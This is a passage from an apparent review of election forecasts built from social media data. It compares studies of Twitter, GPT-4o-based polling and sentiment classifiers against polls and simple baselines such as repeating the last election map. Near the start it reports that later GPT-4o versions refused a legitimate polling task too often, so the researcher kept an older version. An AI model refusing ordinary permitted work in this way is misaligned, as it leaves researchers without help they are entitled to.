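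GPT-4o then estimates the person's sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote, and PoSSUM keeps them only if the sample still lacks people like them. It then downloads more of their recent posts, 20 for people found through political searches and 40 for the others, and GPT-4o uses these to predict how they will vote. Cerina words the question in four ways and takes the most common answer, since small differences in wording can change the result. Finally, MRP adjusts the answers to match the adult population, including how each state voted in 2020.

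Cerina notes that language models can rely on stereotypes when they make these guesses, which exaggerates the link between, say, race and voting. He designed the statistical model to reduce this exaggeration. He also had to keep using a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 because later versions refused the task too often.

PoSSUM's last poll covered 1,054 users between 17 and 26 October 2024, whereas earlier studies used millions of tweets. Cerina published the poll on X and GitHub during the campaign, and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the election result could not have influenced the predictions. The poll predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.) and gave Trump a 65% chance of winning the election. Its state-level estimates were less biased than those of most established pollsters.

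A forecast that repeated the 2020 result would have been right in 45 of the 51 contests. The six states that changed hands all moved from Joe Biden to Trump, so a forecast that started from 2020 mainly had to detect one national shift. PoSSUM detected it, but it used past results to adjust the sample, and one of its four ways of asking GPT-4o about votes also included them, so it is hard to tell how much the posts contributed.

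## Did other social media forecasts of 2016 do better?

Several other researchers tried to predict or reconstruct the 2016 general election from social media. Most came closer to the result than Tunggawan and Soelistio, who predicted Sanders and Cruz as the nominees. But the forecast nearest to the national vote relied on polls. Of the two that pointed to Trump, one got his vote share wrong by several points and the other gave no vote share. The polls are the standard for judging all of these forecasts.

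### The polls and the odds

The national polls in 2016 were close to the result, though many people remember that year's polls as a failure. On average, they had Clinton ahead by 3.2 points, and she won the popular vote by 2.1, according to *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023), a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. Individual national polls were off by about 2 points on her lead on average, according to *Predicting 2016 State Election Results* by the polling firm Langer Research Associates. In 2020 the average miss was 4.5 points (AAPOR, 2022).

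The state polls did worse in the states that decided the election. On average, they had Clinton ahead by 4.0 points in Michigan and 3.7 in Pennsylvania, according to FiveThirtyEight figures in *Accuracy of 2016 Polls* (2016). Trump won both by less than a point, so the polls were off by more than 4 points in each state. Kennedy and colleagues found good evidence that many state pollsters had too many college graduates in their samples and did not correct for it. They also found that people changed their minds late. About 13% of Wisconsin voters chose a candidate in the final week, and they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. If they had split evenly, Trump's margin would have been almost 4 points smaller and he would have lost the state.

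Forecasters turned these polls into widely differing odds. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Crane and Martin, 2017) lists the chances that four forecasters gave Clinton on election day. The last column shows the Brier score, a standard penalty that here equals the square of the chance given to the loser. Zero is perfect, and giving each candidate a 50% chance would score 0.25.

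| Forecaster | Clinton | Trump | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 72% | 28% | 0.52 |
| The New York Times | 85% | 15% | 0.72 |
| The Huffington Post | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 1% | 0.98 |

Crane and Martin also report that The New York Times gave Clinton a 91% chance. A single election is a weak test of such odds, since a forecaster who gives Clinton 72% expects to be wrong more than a quarter of the time, though one who gives her 99% should rarely be wrong.

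Much of the disagreement was about how likely the polls were to be wrong in several states at once. Suppose Clinton's lead in each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had a 25% chance of being false. If the errors were independent, Trump's chance of winning all three would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1.6%. If one mistake affected the polls in all three states, his chance would be 25%. After the election, Sam Wang, co-founder of the Princeton Election Consortium, blamed unusually bad state polls. Crane and Martin reply that deciding how much to trust the data is the forecaster's job.

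### A Twitter trend that followed the polls

In October 2016, *Predicting election trends with Twitter* (Bovet, Morone and Makse, 2016) analysed 73 million tweets from June to the start of September and found Clinton ahead. But it questioned whether she would win, because Trump's supporters outnumbered hers among the users who interacted most. The full study, *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (Bovet, Morone and Makse, 2018), extended the collection to election day. It covered 171 million tweets by 11 million people, making it the largest of the Twitter studies.

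They labeled tweets by hashtag rather than paying people to do it. They started from four hashtags that declare a side (#MAGA, #ImWithHer, #NeverTrump and #NeverHillary) and looked for others that often appeared in the same tweets, checking the additions by hand. Tweets with these hashtags formed a training set of more than a million, half for each side. They then deleted the hashtags that had supplied the labels, so that the classifier had to learn from the rest of the tweet. It was 81% accurate in ten-fold cross-validation, against 50% for always giving the same answer. That is nearly 15 points below Tunggawan and Soelistio's average, yet its picture of the race was far more realistic.

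Each day, Bovet and colleagues counted a user as a supporter of whichever candidate most of their tweets that day favoured. On average 55% of users were for Clinton and 40% for Trump, with the rest evenly split. To compare this with The New York Times's average of national polls, they left out undecided users and voters, smoothed the daily Twitter figures over 13 days and fitted a straight line:

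Clinton's share in the polls = 0.185 × her share on Twitter + 0.415

The two series then matched closely, with a correlation of 0.93 and a typical gap of 0.31 points.

Most of that agreement on the level comes from the two fitted numbers. If Clinton had 58% of Twitter users, the line would put her at 52.2% in the polls. At 50%, it would still put her at 50.8%, and she would be behind only if her Twitter share fell below 46%. A ten-point change in her Twitter share changes the estimate by less than two points. The researchers accept that Twitter cannot give the exact percentages and claim only that it follows the trend.

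Bovet and colleagues also claim that Twitter was about ten days ahead of the polls. The first version of their paper gave separate leads of 6 days for Clinton and 15 for Trump. The later version drops undecided voters and minor candidates, so the two candidates' shares always add up to 100% and must move on the same day. Part of the lead arises because polling averages mix new polls with older ones. They also mention the time pollsters need to conduct and compile their surveys.

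To test the lead more strictly, they fitted everything on data up to 1 September and then, until election day, estimated the polls seven days ahead. The table compares these estimates with those from three methods that used only the polls.

| Method | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Extending the polls' last three weeks in a straight line | 1.19 |
| Repeating the polls' average from the summer | 0.83 |
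| Twitter | 0.40 |
| ARIMA, a model that predicts a series from its own past values | 0.33 |

The Twitter method did much better than the two crude methods and only slightly worse than ARIMA, even though ARIMA received new polls throughout the autumn and the Twitter method used none after 1 September. That is a real achievement, and the method could be useful where polls are scarce. But all these errors were measured against the polls, not the votes, so a method that matched the polls exactly would also have reproduced their mistakes.

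### Counting the same campaign in different ways

Before any fitting, the Twitter figures depended heavily on what the researchers counted. Trump's supporters posted an average of 3.9 tweets a day and Clinton's 2.6. Clinton led 55–40 in the daily figures, and 64–28 when Bovet and colleagues counted each person once over the whole five months. The difference implies that a typical Trump supporter posted on about 1.7 times as many days as a typical Clinton supporter, and so was counted more often in the daily figures.

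Other measures put Trump ahead. In *Trump vs. Hillary*, Darwish, Magdy and Zanouda (2017) took the 50 most retweeted tweets of each day from 1 September to the election and had an annotator mark whom each one helped. Tweets that helped Trump received 58.6% of the retweets, and tweets that helped Clinton received 34.3%. Tweets from Trump's own account drew 8.7 million of the 26 million retweets, and tweets from Clinton's drew 4.7 million. The table converts each measure into Trump's share of the two candidates' total.

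| What the researchers counted | Trump's share |
|---|---|
| Tweets with hashtags for only one side (Bovet and colleagues) | 76% |
| Retweets of the most popular tweets (Darwish and colleagues) | 63% |
| People who posted those one-sided hashtags (Bovet and colleagues) | 58% |
| People posting on an average day (Bovet and colleagues) | 42% |
| Everyone who posted, counted once (Bovet and colleagues) | 30% |
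| Actual votes | 48.9% |

Tunggawan recommended counting each person once, but doing so here gives an estimate 19 points too low. The daily count is closer because Clinton's supporters were overrepresented on Twitter but Trump's posted on more days, so the two errors partly offset each other.

The day-to-day changes are also hard to interpret. On 28 October, FBI director James Comey told Congress that investigators had found more emails that might be relevant to their Clinton inquiry, and Trump's share on Twitter jumped. Bovet and colleagues found that such jumps came mostly from Clinton's supporters posting less, while the number of Trump supporters barely changed. Her supporters posted more during conventions and debates and less in between, so the trend mainly reflected changes in their activity. The Xbox poll had shown the same pattern in 2012. If Twitter and the 2016 polls both measured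 enthusiasm in this way, they could agree without either measuring how people would vote.

### A blend of tweets and surveys

Ceron, Curini and Iacus, who had earlier estimated French election results from tweets, used the polls differently. They described their method in December 2016 in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog at The Washington Post. From 19 September, they measured positive and negative tweets about each candidate, and tweets in which people said whom they would vote for. They spent two weeks working out a formula that related these measures to the national polls on RealClearPolitics. Two of the measures, the share of negative comments about Trump and the number of people saying they would vote for Clinton, explained 97% of the movement in the polls. From 3 October, they applied the same formula to new tweets.

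On the eve of the election, the formula put Clinton ahead by 1.2 points, 0.9 points off her actual lead. The average of the national polls was 1.1 points off, so the two were about equally accurate. The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula only had to fit 14 days of a slowly moving average. The forecast also relied partly on polls, which supplied its scale.

The blend had Trump passing Clinton in early October and again on the day of Comey's letter, which Ceron and colleagues took as a sign that social media showed a tight race. But both of their measures would also fall if Clinton's supporters went quiet, as they seem to have done that day.

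They suggested that social media could help with "shy" Trump supporters, people who would not admit their choice to a pollster. Kennedy and colleagues found that some Trump voters revealed their choice only after the election, but could not tell whether these voters had hidden it or decided late. Several other tests for shy voters found no evidence of them.

For the states, Ceron and colleagues had to rely on the 2% to 5% of tweets that carried a location. They got Ohio, Florida, Nevada and Colorado right. Their forecast for Pennsylvania kept switching between the candidates. In Michigan they had Clinton ahead by half a point, much closer than the polls, but they missed Trump's rise in Wisconsin and Iowa. They gave Clinton a 59% chance of becoming president. That forecast scores 0.35 on the penalty used for the other forecasters, better than all four but worse than a coin toss. They published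 these figures after the vote, as what the method "would have" predicted.

### Nine states out of nine

One study appears to have predicted the states correctly. In *Election Bias*, Anuta, Churchin and Luo (2017) asked after the election whether Twitter could have beaten the polls. They used about 3 million tweets by roughly 750,000 people they could place in the United States, and scored how positive each tweet was with VADER, a program that combines a word list with a few rules. They then added up each person's scores for Trump and for Clinton, and counted the person as a voter for the candidate with the higher total.

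This rule treats an attack on one candidate as a vote for the other. It also adds the same score to both sides when a tweet names both candidates, as nearly half the tweets collected by Ebrahimi and colleagues did, so those tweets don't help show whom a person supports. More than 250,000 people had equal totals and were left out. Of the remaining 481,357, the rule classified 52.4% as Trump supporters. Trump's actual two-party share was 49.0% in the count that Anuta and colleagues used, so their estimate was 3.4 points too high and gave the wrong winner of the popular vote. The final polls from eight national pollsters underestimated Trump by 1.0 point on average. The tweet collection also ran until 10 November, two days after the vote, so some of the tweets may have been reactions to his victory.

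Anuta and colleagues then repeated the exercise in nine states and compared the results with two sets of state polls. The figures are Trump's two-party shares.

| State | Result | Twitter | UPI/CVoter poll | Washington Post poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 34.7% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 36.4% |
| New York | 38.9% | 46.8% | 39.2% | 37.8% |
| Tennessee | 63.6% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 62.2% |
| Texas | 54.8% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
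| Ohio | 54.5% | 54.9% | 50.6% | 51.9% |
| Wisconsin | 50.5% | 52.4% | 45.7% | 48.7% |
| Pennsylvania | 50.6% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 48.1% |
| Minnesota | 49.2% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Michigan | 50.2% | 53.4% | 47.9% | 49.4% |
| Average error, all nine, in points | | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Average error, last five, in points | | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

The Texas result needed correcting because the paper lists the same figures for Texas as for New York, 58.8% for Clinton and 37.5% for Trump, although Trump won Texas. If Anuta and colleagues had used those figures, their Twitter estimate for Texas would have been almost 15 points too high and would have named the wrong winner. But they report an error of −1.2 points, which implies a result of 54.8% for Trump, and their errors for the two Texas polls imply the same figure to within a tenth of a point. So the mistake is in the printed table, not the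 calculation.

The Twitter estimates were right about the winner in all nine states. Both sets of polls wrongly had Clinton ahead in Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Michigan, and assuming that each state would vote for the same party as in 2012 would have been right in only five. In the five battleground states at the bottom of the table, the average error of the Twitter estimates was less than half that of either set of polls.

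But the Twitter estimates varied much less between states than the real results did. Trump's real share ran from 34.7% in California to 63.6% in Tennessee, a range of 28.9 points, while the Twitter estimate rose by only 9.5 points between the same two states, about a third as much. The tweets did contain information, because Trump's estimated share was generally higher where he did better. But the method pulled every estimate towards the middle, which causes large errors in lopsided states and small ones in close states. Predicting an exact tie in every state, without using Twitter, would have given an average error of 1.3 points in the five battlegrounds, almost as low as Twitter's 1.1 and much lower than the polls' error.

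Mislabelling would produce this pattern. If a program is right about two thirds of the time for each side, the share it measures moves by only a third of a point for each point of real change. Twitter users in different states may also be more alike than voters are.

### Why a right winner can come from a wrong vote share

An estimate has the right winner whenever it falls on the same side of 50% as the result, however far off it is. In Michigan, the Washington Post poll had the wrong winner because it put Trump at 49.4%, which was 0.8 points too low. The Twitter estimate of 53.4% had the right winner, although it was 3.2 points too high.

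So a forecast can overestimate the eventual winner and still pass this test. The polls underestimated Trump in all five battlegrounds, while the Twitter method overestimated him. If Clinton had won Wisconsin and Michigan by a point, with the tweets unchanged, the Twitter method would have been wrong in both states and the polls would have been right.

The closest calls also depended on how a small number of people were labelled. In Minnesota, the method counted 1,390 people for Clinton and 1,353 for Trump, so changing the label of 19 of them would have changed the predicted winner. In Pennsylvania, 60 out of 7,772 would have been enough. Even if these had been random samples of voters with no labelling mistakes, the margins of error would have been about 1.9 and 1.1 points, larger than the gap between the predicted winner's share and 50% in either state. Anuta and colleagues concluded that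 Twitter had done worse than the polls both nationally and in the states.

A forecast can also have a high success rate because most of the outcomes it predicts are the same. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Forecast Presidential Election Using Twitter Data?*, tried to predict which candidate won each county in Georgia from tweets and local economic growth. They used only tweets with a location, and had to remove more than 2,000 assigned to rural Wilkinson County because Twitter had placed every tweet marked only "Georgia" at the centre of the state. A ready-made sentiment program then scored the 57,912 tweets left after all the cleaning. On 100 tweets that people had also scored, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 49% for always answering "negative".

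The tweets came from 8,346 people in 122 of Georgia's 159 counties. Liu and colleagues report that their preferred model, a decision tree, predicted county winners with 81% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation. But Trump won 99 of the 122 counties, so predicting Trump everywhere would also have been 81% accurate. Four of the nine methods they tried had accuracies within a tenth of a point of this figure. For three of those, the share of each candidate's counties correctly identified averaged 50% across the two candidates, as it would for a program that gave every county to Trump and so found all of his and none of Clinton's. The decision tree did find some of Clinton's counties, but it missed some of Trump's.

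The models that predicted vote shares were typically 15 points off, but their combined estimates correctly gave Clinton less than half of Georgia's vote. Liu and colleagues fitted the decision tree to all the counties and got 97% of them right, but they caution that this "is not a real prediction", since the model had already used the results. Dividing the counties into ten parts did not solve this, because every training set still contained results of the same election from other counties. A real forecast would have to use a formula learned from an earlier election.

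### MogIA and its winning streak

The best-known forecast of a Trump victory from social media came from Sanjiv Rai, founder of the Indian start-up Genic.ai. On 28 October 2016, *Donald Trump Wins Presidential Election, AI Predicts* (Crowe, 2016) reported that Rai's system, MogIA, predicted that Trump would win. MogIA used 20 million data points from Google, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to measure engagement, meaning how much people interacted with material about each candidate. Trump's engagement was 25% higher than Obama's at its peak in 2008.

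Rai told reporters that MogIA had correctly predicted the last three presidential elections and both of the 2016 primary contests. Newspapers repeated this as fact, including in the headlines *AI system that correctly predicted last 3 US elections* (Buncombe, 2016) and *An AI system that accurately predicted the last three US elections* (IBTimes UK). After the vote, Nature World News (2016) pointed out that nobody had publicly verified the earlier results.

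The news reports include no vote shares, state forecasts, formula for predicting a winner from engagement, or dated copy of an earlier prediction. The 2004 success is especially puzzling because YouTube started in 2005 and Twitter in 2006, so MogIA must have used quite different data for that election, if it made a forecast at all. The comparison with Obama is also doubtful, because far more people used social media in 2016 than in 2008. According to IBTimes UK, Rai acknowledged this and the system's trouble telling praise from criticism. He argued that negative attention had helped Trump in the primaries.

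MogIA nevertheless correctly predicted Trump's win when most forecasters were wrong. The table compares it with the other national forecasts. Clinton's actual lead in the popular vote was 2.1 points.

| Forecast | Published | Clinton's lead | Error in lead | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Monkey Cage | December 2016 | 1.2 points | 0.9 points | Clinton |
| National polls, on average | Before the vote | 3.2 points | 1.1 points | Clinton, in the four forecasters' odds |
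| Anuta and colleagues | 2017 | −4.8 points | About 7 points | Trump, judging by nine states |
| Bovet and colleagues, first version | October 2016 | Ahead, no vote margin | Unknown | Clinton, with doubts |
| MogIA | October 2016 | None given | Unknown | Trump |

The two forecasts with the smallest errors pointed to the wrong winner. The only forecast published before the vote that pointed to Trump gave no figures to check, so its reputation rests on its streak of correct predictions.

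A streak of three is not rare. A person who tosses a coin before each election has a one in eight chance of being right three times running. The chance that at least one of *n* coin-tossers is right *k* times in a row is:

1 − (1 − 1/2^*k*)^*n*

| Correct predictions in a row | Chance for one coin-tosser | Expected number among 100 | Chance of at least one among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Rai's claim for 2004 to 2012) | 1 in 8 | 12.5 | 93% |
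| 4 (adding the 2016 election) | 1 in 16 | 6.3 | 72% |
| 6 (adding both 2016 primaries) | 1 in 64 | 1.6 | 27% |

Many people forecast presidential elections, and reporters tend to write about the ones who have been right so far. Comparing the streak to coin tosses also makes it look harder than it was, because a forecaster could do better than chance by following the polls. If following the polls gives an 80% chance of being right each time, about half of the forecasters who do so will be right three times in a row.

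Predicting Trump's win in 2016 was harder because most polls had Clinton ahead, and a correct prediction deserves some weight. Suppose that among 1,000 forecasting systems, ten have real skill and are right 90% of the time, while the other 990 are tossing coins. After four elections, about 6.6 of the skilled systems and 62 of the coin-tossers will have a perfect record, so a system with that record has roughly a 10% chance of being skilled. This assumes that MogIA made its three earlier predictions before the results were known, as Rai said it did. If only the 2016 prediction counts, about 9 skilled systems and 495 coin-tossers would have been right, and the chance that MogIA is skilled falls below 2%.

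## What would a forecast without any posts have scored?

Many election results are easy to guess, so doing better than a coin toss proves little. Most American states vote for the party they chose last time, and most members of Congress who run again win. A forecaster who knows only these base rates, meaning how often each outcome generally happens, can get about nine results in ten right. A forecast from posts should therefore be compared with a baseline, the score of a simple rule that uses no posts.

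### Repeating the last map

The simplest rule for forecasting a presidential election is that every state votes as it did four years earlier. The table shows which states voted differently.

| Election | States that changed party | States the rule gets right | President it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Indiana, North Carolina | 48 of 50 | Obama (right) |
| 2016 | Florida, Iowa, Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 44 of 50 | Clinton (wrong) |
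| 2020 | Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 45 of 50 | Trump (wrong) |
| 2024 | Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 44 of 50 | Harris (wrong) |

The changes for 2012 and 2016 come from the map site 270toWin's *Same Since 2012* and *Same Since 2016*, and those for 2020 come from Electoral Vote Map's *2020 Election Results*. The National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results* show that Harris lost Nevada and the five states Biden had gained.

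Predicting that each state would vote as it had in the previous election was right for about 88% to 90% of states in the last three presidential elections, but it gave the wrong president every time. A forecaster can therefore get about 90% of states right using only the previous result and still get the winner wrong.

The rule works so well because few states are in doubt. According to National Popular Vote's *40 States Voted for Same Party in 5 Presidential Elections 2008–2024*, 39 states and Washington, D.C., voted for the same party in all five elections. A method could beat copying only in the other eleven. Even the close states are mostly known in advance. Roll Call (2024) reported that seven of the eight closest states in 2020 were among the eight closest in 2024. In 1992, 22 states changed party, but no election since has changed more than 11, according to USAFacts' *What are the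 current swing states*.

Jahanbakhsh and Moon predicted 38 states correctly in 2012, but the rule that each state votes as it did in the previous election got 48 right. Only two states changed party that year, so at least ten of their twelve mistakes were in states that voted as they had in 2008.

### A 96% score for 2020

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Hybrid Method of Sentiment Analysis and Machine Learning Algorithm*, tried to predict the 2020 winner in each state and Washington, D.C. They gave their classifiers census figures, economic data, polling averages from August to election day, and the shares of tweets about each party's candidate that were positive and negative. RoBERTa, a neural language model, labelled the 1.7 million tweets. On 150 tweets that the researchers had labelled by hand, it matched their labels 68% of the time.

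The study trained on the 2012 and 2016 elections and tested on 2020, which is the right order for a forecast. Its results are below, with the no-change rule added.

| Method | Share of 51 contests right |
|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 96% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (a neural network) | 96% |
| Vote among the other six classifiers | 94% |
| **Repeating the 2016 map** | **90%** |
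| Logistic regression | 90% |
| Naive Bayes | 88% |
| Support vector machine | 86% |
| Random forest | 76% |

Three of the seven beat the rule, one matched it and three did worse, although all seven had the polls.

The top scores also depend on a threshold that Feng and colleagues seem to have chosen using the election result. Each classifier gives a state a probability of voting Republican, and would normally call it Republican above 50%. They raised the threshold to 90%, which gives Biden every state between 50% and 90%. They justified this by pointing to states that had moved, such as Arizona and Georgia, and took the number from a curve that plots the share of Republican states a model correctly identifies against the share of Democratic states it wrongly calls Republican. Drawing that curve requires knowing who won, and the paper describes no separate data for setting the threshold.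 They also appear to confuse finding 90% of the Republican states with requiring a 90% probability.

Feng and colleagues published enough to work out their models' scores at the ordinary threshold. Biden won 26 of the 51 contests and Trump won 25. Gradient boosting correctly predicted 77% of Biden's wins, or 20, and all of Trump's, for a total of 45. The neural network correctly predicted 22 of Biden's wins and 24 of Trump's, for a total of 46. Predicting that every contest would go to the same party as in 2016 also gets 46.

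The higher threshold helped in 2020 because all five states that changed parties moved to the Democrats. In 2016 and 2024 every change was to the Republicans, so a rule that gave doubtful states to the Democrats would have pushed the forecast in the wrong direction.

The tweets' contribution is unclear. Adding them did not change gradient boosting's predictions. It cut the neural network's errors from seven to two, but the network was trained on only 102 past results, and the threshold was already tuned. In the decision trees, the two polling averages had 40% of the weight and the tweets about 9%.

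The classifiers scored 88% to 95% in cross-validation over all three elections, which is again less impressive than it seems. If Feng and colleagues split the 153 results at random, the training data usually included the same state in other years, and 43 of the 51 states (counting DC) voted the same way all three times. Copying a state's result from one of its other two elections, picked at random, would be right about 90% of the time.

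### Measuring skill

Forecasters in many fields report how much better they did than a baseline. One common form is:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For state winners, the error can be the number of contests the forecast got wrong. The no-change rule got five wrong in 2020. The best classifiers got two wrong, so their skill was 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. At the ordinary threshold, gradient boosting got six wrong, so its skill was 1 − 6/5, or −0.2, even though it was right in 88% of the contests.

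Jahanbakhsh and Moon's forecast had a skill of 1 − 12/2, or −5, in 2012. Cerina's PoSSUM had a skill of 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, in 2024.

Bovet and colleagues' Twitter estimate of the 2016 polls did better than repeating the polls' summer average (skill 0.52) but worse than the ARIMA model (skill −0.21). Because the result depends on the baseline, a researcher should name the baseline and not pick the weakest one.

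### Tweets against the last vote

Gayo-Avello reviewed the field in 2013 and knew of no accepted baseline for predicting vote shares, so he proposed using the previous election's shares as the forecast. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, followed in brackets by the skill score calculated from his error figures.

| Election | Repeating the last vote | Counting tweets | Sentiment analysis |
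|---|---|---|---|
| US president 2008, seven states | 5.86 | 15.87 (−1.71) | 13.10 (−1.24) |
| Germany 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 (0.56) | none |
| US Senate 2010, six races | 8.85 | 17.12 (−0.93) | 7.58 (0.14) |
| Ireland 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 (0.11) | 3.67 (0.41) |
| Singapore 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 (−0.56) | none |
| Netherlands, Senate 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 (0.63) | 2.00 (0.16) |
| France, presidential run-off 2012 | 4.70 | none | 3.26 (0.31) |
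| France, legislative first round 2012 | 4.68 | none | 2.38 (0.49) |

Counting tweets predicted the results in Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands more accurately than assuming that the previous election's results would repeat, but it was less accurate in Singapore and both American cases. Other researchers dispute the German figure. In 2008, counting tweets was nearly three times as far off as assuming that nothing had changed since 2004. The sentiment estimates were still twice as far off as that assumption after weighting by age.

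Sentiment analysis did better, beating the baseline in five of six cases, but the Irish and Dutch methods also used polling data, so some of their accuracy came from the polls. The evidence for posts alone is the two French elections and a narrow win across six Senate races. The French result is the strongest, because the researchers used a better method than a word list and because the baseline, which repeated the previous run-off result, wrongly had Sarkozy re-elected with 53%.

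Unlike raw errors, skill also lets us compare elections. The Dutch sentiment error of 2.00 points is smaller than the French run-off's 3.26, but Dutch voters spread their votes over many parties, so each party's share is small and so is the error. Measured against the last vote, the French forecast had about twice the skill of the Dutch one. The better version of Choy and colleagues' 2012 model had a skill of only 0.05 against repeating the 2008 result.

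### The incumbency rule

A simple way to forecast a congressional race without any posts is to pick the incumbent. *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, by Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello, reports that incumbents won 91.6% of the races they ran in 2008 and 84.5% in 2010, a year of great discontent. The paper argues that the baseline for any competent predictor is the long-run incumbent win rate of roughly 90%, not the 50% of a coin toss.

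Facebook claimed after the 2010 elections that its data had predicted the winners of 74% of House races and 81% of Senate races. Both figures are below the incumbents' 84.5% win rate, though the comparison is slightly rough because some seats had no incumbent running. Google search data did worse in a study that Metaxas and colleagues describe, correctly predicting 81% of one group of races in 2008 and 34% of the same group in 2010.

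Counts of posts can also score well by favouring incumbents, who usually win. Huberty (2013), in *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, found that in 2012 the median House candidate of the party holding the seat got about three and a half times as many tweets as the median opponent.

Huberty also trained a model on pairs of words in tweets about the 2010 House candidates. Its most useful terms included "congressman" and "rep" next to a candidate's name, which again mark the incumbent. It called about 91% of the 2010 races correctly, compared with 79% for the rule that the party holding the seat wins, so its skill was roughly 0.5. Huberty then published the model's forecasts daily before the 2012 vote. In districts with an incumbent party, the model was right 88% of the time and the incumbency rule 91%, a skill of about −0.3, so whatever the model had learned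 beyond incumbency in 2010 did not help it predict the 2012 races.

### Why five elections are few

A forecaster who beats the baseline may just have been lucky, and presidential elections provide few chances to find out. Only five have taken place since Twitter opened. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that a forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing coins. After five elections, that chance is 70%.

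The state results seem to offer a way out, since five elections produce 255 of them, counting Washington, D.C. But forecasting errors in different states tend to go together. Grimmer and colleagues show this with a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy:

variance = σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

Here σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong call, ρ is the correlation between calls in the same election, N is the number of states and T is the number of elections. Adding states shrinks only the left-hand term. If ρ were 0.2 (an invented value), the 255 results would give as much information as about 23 independent ones. The formula also assumes that every state is equally hard to call, which overstates how much the results reveal, because most states never changed party. The states that did change in 2016, 2020 and 2024 all moved in the same direction each time, so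 each of those elections tested little more than whether a forecaster had spotted one national shift.

### Can a baseline foresee change?

A rule of no change is useful as a baseline for measuring forecasts, not as a forecast itself. Defenders of forecasts from posts can fairly object that the rule misses every change by design and that nobody needs a forecast for California, and the rule did name the wrong president three times in a row. The skill score counts both the changes a forecast correctly predicts and those it wrongly predicts. In 2020, Feng and colleagues' tuned gradient boosting correctly predicted three of the five states that changed and predicted no false changes, while their neural network correctly predicted all five but wrongly predicted changes in Alaska and Florida.

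If posts do reveal change, they should help most in close races. Huberty tested this with a formula that combined each party's share of tweets with its previous vote. In House races that finished within ten points, the formula was right 63% of the time in 2010 and 53% in 2012. Leaving the tweets out made almost no difference to its overall accuracy. In *Can we vote with our tweet?*, Huberty (2015) later concluded that every known method based on social media had failed at forecasting elections before they happened.

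Political scientists have long forecast presidential elections from economic growth and the record of the party in power, often months ahead and without using posts. Grimmer and colleagues found that ten such forecasts of the 2016 two-party vote were on average 0.6 points off, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 points for two well-known forecasts based on polls. Anuta and colleagues' Twitter estimate, made after the vote, missed by 3.4 points.

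Gayo-Avello acknowledges that a forecast can't repeat the last vote for a new party or coalition, which has no previous result. Nomination contests have the same problem because their candidates are usually new, so the natural baseline there is the polls.

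## Why do studies made after an election report success?

In Germany's 2009 election, counting tweets predicted the result more accurately than assuming each party would get the same share of the vote as last time. But a new party with a large online following also ran, and the count only works if the researcher leaves that party out.

### The German count

In *Election Forecasts With Twitter* (2011), a longer version of their 2010 paper, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues analysed 104,003 tweets posted from 13 August to 19 September 2009, before Germany's parliamentary election on 27 September. The tweets named one of the six parties in parliament or one of their leading politicians. For the forecast, the researchers counted only party names, and the shares of mentions ranked all six parties correctly. Six polling institutes that published polls in the same weeks had average errors of 1.1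 to 1.7 points, and the tweet count was about as accurate as the least accurate of them.

Tumasjan and colleagues accepted that Twitter users were not representative of voters. They argued that Twitter might still work like a financial market, because people follow accounts that prove reliable and retweet information they find useful. They thought this would sort good information from bad, so their result was unlikely to be luck. Unlike traders, Twitter users lose no money when they are wrong, but the researchers replied that prediction markets without real money have done as well as those with it.

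### A seventh party

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count with tweets they collected themselves. For the same six parties and dates, they found 178,825 mentions, compared with 102,666 in the original study, and their average error was even smaller, at 1.51 points. They then added the Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet policy and had many active supporters online.

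| Party | Original count | Repeat count | Votes, six parties | Repeat count with Pirates | Votes, seven parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (conservatives) | 30.1% | 28.6% | 29.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| CSU (CDU's Bavarian sister party) | 5.6% | 4.7% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| SPD (social democrats) | 26.6% | 22.6% | 24.5% | 14.7% | 24.0% |
| FDP (liberals) | 17.3% | 17.2% | 15.5% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
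| The Left | 12.4% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Greens | 8.0% | 14.2% | 11.4% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Pirate Party | | | | 34.8% | 2.1% |
| Average error, in points | 1.65 | 1.51 | | 9.4 | |

The Pirate Party had about 95,000 mentions, nearly twice as many as the CDU, Chancellor Angela Merkel's party, so the method would have predicted that the Pirates would win the election.

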